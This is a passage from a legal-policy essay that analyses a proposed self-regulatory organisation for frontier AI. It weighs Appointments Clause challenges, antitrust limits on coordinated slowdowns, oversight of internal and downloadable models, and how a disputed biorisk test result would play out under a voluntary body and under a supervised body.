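The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks such a board would be unconstitutional in any case. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) bases this argument on the Appointments Clause. The president must nominate, and the Senate must confirm, officers of the United States, meaning people who exercise significant executive power. Congress may allow simpler appointments only for "inferior" officers. FINRA examines firms, writes rules and enforces federal law, but its leaders haven't been appointed in this way. Morgan concludes that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, so Congress can't copy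 it for AI. The foundation has made the same argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

Thomas's design, published a week before Morgan's article, addresses a different constitutional concern. Its supervisor would approve every rule, hear appeals and share the power to enforce. That oversight helps with private nondelegation but doesn't make the SRO's governors properly appointed officers.

So far, courts have rejected the Appointments Clause argument against self-regulators because they are private. Howell did so for FINRA, and the Fifth Circuit did so in the horse-racing case, although it was otherwise hostile to that law. The Fifth Circuit relied on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak. Under *Lebron*, a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by a special law to pursue public goals and keeps permanent authority to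 appoint most of its directors.

Most of Thomas's board would clearly be private under this test, because industry members and sitting governors would choose new governors. The first independent governors are a harder case, because Thomas suggests that the statute could name them or that a committee including the supervisor and political representatives could choose them. A single round of appointments is not permanent control, but a challenger could cite it to argue that the board is not private. It would be safer to let an outside nominating committee choose the first board, as the horse-racing law did.

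Morgan's view could still prevail if the Supreme Court focused more on what these bodies do and less on who appoints them. Congress could prepare for that by specifying in the statute that if a court struck down the SRO's enforcement role, the supervisor would take it over and the SRO would continue testing.

### Antitrust

A private AI body without statutory backing avoids most of these constitutional problems, but it could face antitrust claims. Suppose three developers agree not to release a model until it passes a shared test. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company harmed by an illegal agreement can recover three times its losses. Courts usually weigh a shared technical standard's benefits against its harm to competition, so they might allow a well-designed test.

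A slowdown would be riskier. If the three companies agreed not to train a larger model before July, they would be limiting what they produce, and courts generally condemn agreements between rivals to limit output without weighing the benefits. A good motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Thomas's first argument for an SRO resembles the society's.

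Demis Hassabis has suggested that the new body could start a coordinated slowdown if safety research fell behind the technology, according to Le360 (2026). David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump, responded to such ideas by warning of an AI cartel and urging each company to act alone. A company could legally slow down on its own, but it would lose ground to competitors that did not.

Le360 also reports that even a purely private body would need a law to protect it from charges of collusion. That claim is too broad to cover SAFA's least controversial work, such as a common form for incident reports, which hardly restricts competition. The companies can also lobby together for a compulsory slowdown, because antitrust law does not punish them for petitioning the government. For anything riskier, SAFA could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would sue, though a favorable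 answer would not stop a rival from suing. A 2004 statute reduces the damages a standards organization may owe if it notifies the authorities of its work, but the statute does not protect participating companies.

Stock exchanges have faced the same antitrust problem. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections to two outside dealers without telling the dealers why. The Supreme Court held that exchanges were exempt from antitrust law only as far as was needed for the securities law to work, and that this boycott did not qualify. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected fixed brokerage commissions from antitrust challenge because the SEC had the power to review them and had actively used it. *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) extended this reasoning to how investment banks sell new shares.

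This protection from antitrust law therefore depends on active public supervision and does not cover private side agreements. Investors sued Nasdaq's dealers over the wide spreads, and the dealers paid about $1 billion to settle, even though they belonged to an SRO under SEC supervision.

Until Congress acts, the Defense Production Act offers partial protection from antitrust law. It allows the president to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies when conditions may threaten national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the purpose. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against antitrust claims over it, unless the company acted in order to break antitrust law. Agreements lapse after five years unless the government renews them. In 2020 the Federal Emergency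 Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

An agreement on testing models for hacking ability would fit the Act fairly well. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, especially under a president who has promised not to "stifle" AI. The Act also can't force a company to sign an agreement.

A new statute could do more, but Congress should keep any antitrust exemption narrow. The exemption could cover safety rules that the supervisor had approved and meetings that a government official attended. Antitrust law would still apply to prices, salaries and the division of customers. Exempting anything the companies called "safety coordination" would give the largest developers a way to exclude smaller ones.

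### Models and tests with no close parallel in finance

A brokerage's trade always involves someone else who also has a record of it, but a developer can use a model inside the company for months without any outsider knowing that it exists. Thomas would require internal models to pass the SRO's safety tests too. It is hard to decide when that duty should begin, because a developer can call almost any use an experiment, and a model can do damage while someone is still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The rule would be easier to check if it applied to specific events, such as giving a model internet access or letting it work on its successor. The SRO would still depend on records or on evaluators inside the company to learn that such an event had happened.

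Downloadable models pose a problem for enforcement because anyone can have a copy. Under Thomas's register of tested models, the public would pay for a model's first test. If the model failed, someone could resubmit it with a proposed fix and pay for the second test.

The register wouldn't stop a criminal who has his own copy of a model, and an inspector can't easily tell from a company's product whether the company has weakened the underlying model's safeguards. The SRO could prevent more harm by testing an American model before its developer published it. A developer might object that publishing a model is speech, an argument some courts have accepted for ordinary computer code.

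The SRO would have to regulate foreign developers through American cloud companies, which could offer only the American versions of their models that it had certified. Thomas compares these developers to foreign companies that list their shares in New York and follow American rules without voting on them. But those companies want something that only the exchange can give them, whereas someone in Ohio can often use a Chinese model directly over the internet. A developer's American version could also be safer than its home version, which a hacker abroad could use against American computers. If countries eventually accepted one another's tests, as Google hopes, developers would not have to repeat them, but a country might be lenient with its national champion.

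Secret tests make it harder for a developer to challenge a result. A broker who appeals a FINRA sanction can see the evidence, but an AI developer that saw the questions on a bioweapons test could train its next model to pass. Some of the model's answers might also be dangerous. Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances that sensitive tests would require. Many researchers at American developers are foreign nationals, so the employees who understand a model best may be unable to examine the result.

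One remedy would be to let a few of the developer's staff who have security clearances read the questions and answers in a secure room, then replace the questions before the next test. A judge could review the same material in private. But good test questions are slow and expensive to write. The government also decides who gets a clearance, and courts rarely overrule it. A president who can't remove the SRO's board could still hinder the SRO by refusing clearances to its staff.

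### One refusal under two systems

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on April 1. On March 2 the model scores 58 on a test of biological risk, above the limit of 50. The developer objects that the testers gave the model a search tool that the public version won't have, and refuses to add safeguards or postpone the release.

The table shows how the dispute would proceed under a voluntary body like SAFA and under Thomas's supervised SRO. SAFA's powers are undecided, so the middle column shows what would happen if its members had agreed by contract to let it test their models.

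| 2027 | Voluntary body | Supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The testers report the score to the developer and the body | SRO staff report the score and require further tests and safeguards |
| March 9 | The body offers a second test, which the developer can decline | The developer contests the finding, and settlement talks begin |
| March 20 | The body can criticize the developer in public or expel it | Talks fail, an SRO panel upholds the finding, and the developer appeals to the SRO's board |
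| April 1 | The developer releases the model | Release would be illegal; if the developer goes ahead, the supervisor can suspend the model |
| After April 1 | Agencies and customers can stop buying | The supervisor can seek a large fine; the developer can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court |

The voluntary body can do little after March 20. It could sue for breach of contract if the developer had promised to wait for a passing score, but the developer would argue that the promise was an illegal agreement among rivals. California could also fine a large developer for not following its own safety framework, but the fine would be small, and a loosely worded framework would be hard to breach.

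Expulsion might even help the developer. The developer would no longer have to let the body test its models, and it could tell customers that its competitors had tried to delay a better product. If the body had published the score first, customers would at least know what the dispute was about.

Under the supervised SRO, the appeals will probably not be over by April 1, so the outcome on that date depends on how Congress writes the law. If the law lets a developer release any model that has not been finally rejected, the developer can release its model while the appeal is pending. If the law requires a passing score before release, as Thomas's plan does, the model stays off the market during the appeal.

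The supervisor should still confirm the hold quickly. The D.C. Circuit would not let FINRA put a brokerage out of business before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and a developer could raise the same objection to a private panel's hold on its model. An order from a public official would address much of that objection. The official would need to review the evidence, since a court might not accept merely signing the SRO's report as supervision.

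The developer might also be right about the search tool. Suppose the supervisor has 30 days from March 20 to decide. It orders a second test without the tool, the model scores 46, and the developer releases it on April 19. The false alarm has delayed the release by 18 days. The delay would be easier to defend if Congress had set the deadline in advance and the supervisor had to publish its reasons.

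If the second score is 57, the supervisor can keep the hold in place and the developer can go to court. A president who favors the developer could instead tell the supervisor to lift the hold. The SRO could not prevent that, but a duty to publish both scores would let Congress and the public see what the supervisor had allowed.

If the model is downloadable, every remedy after April 1 comes too late. The supervisor can fine the developer and make American hosts remove the file, but it can't recover copies people have already downloaded. For such a model, the supervisor would have to get a court order before the developer published it.
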